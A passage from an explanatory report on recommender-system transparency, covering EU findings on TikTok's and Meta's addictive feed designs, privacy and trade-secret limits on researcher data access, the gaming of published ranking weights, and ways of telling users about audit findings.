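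The Commission has also investigated platforms' designs directly. In February 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok's infinite scroll and other features could put people into "autopilot mode". TikTok called the findings "categorically false" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). TikTok's parent company could be fined up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. In July the Commission made similar preliminary findings against Facebook and Instagram. Meta would have to disable autoplay and infinite scroll or risk a fine of up to $12 billion (Stanciuc, 2026, in *EU*).

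Anyone can see that a feed scrolls without end, but an allegation about a feedback loop needs evidence of how recommendations change over time. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* makes such an allegation about the "rabbit hole effect" of TikTok's recommender. Scripted accounts could test how quickly the feed narrows, but only data from real users would show how often that happens to them. The Commission's findings are preliminary, and TikTok can contest them.

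The law may change, as the Commission has proposed the KIDS Act and the Digital Fairness Act. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) point out in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that "addictive design" appears for the first time in the operative provisions of EU legislative texts.

### Privacy, secrecy, cost and gaming

The case for privacy is strongest for individual histories, because a list of every video someone has watched can reveal their health or politics even without a name attached. The GDPR therefore limits researchers to the data they strictly need, which is awkward for exploratory work, as *Beyond Disinformation* (2026) notes. But many questions don't require such histories. Powermeter recorded the position of each click without storing what people searched for or which sites they visited. The video site could similarly report how often it showed concert recordings to each broad group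 of viewers.

Trade secrecy is a weaker reason to withhold ranking weights now that X has published its own. Giving vetted researchers access is a reasonable compromise for more sensitive details, such as fraud thresholds, because they can check these details without publishing them.

Publishing weights encourages some gaming. Antipov reports that X weights copying a post's link 40 times as heavily as a like, so people may organise groups to copy one another's links. But X applies this weight to the predicted probability that a viewer will copy the link, so these groups succeed only if they change the model's predictions. Narayanan argues that the risk of gaming isn't a good reason for secrecy, since platforms can detect gaming and make their rankings harder to game.

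Outsiders bear most of the expense and work of documenting the loop. X charges researchers for data except in cases covered by the Digital Services Act, and auditing code takes a great deal of work. AI may reduce that work. Bekavac and Mayer used Anthropic's Claude models to trace references through X's code, then verified each claim themselves.

### Getting findings to the people affected

Research papers won't reach many of the people their findings concern, but platforms could show users some findings directly. In August 2026, X announced a tool that would show users whether its systems had limited the visibility of their account or posts, according to PCWPlus' *Most már megnézheted, hogy az X algoritmusa visszafogta-e a posztjaidat*. The tool would help people who post, but it wouldn't show readers which posts they had missed.

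Researchers who collect donated data could send each donor a comparison with other people, such as "you saw two concert recordings last month, while viewers with similar interests saw nine." The video site's Reward Report could require the same notice whenever a trigger fires. To reach concert fans who had already closed their accounts, the site would have to email them, if it still had permission, or publish the finding where they might see it. The notice should also give people a way to respond, such as asking for more concert recordings or complaining to the regulator.
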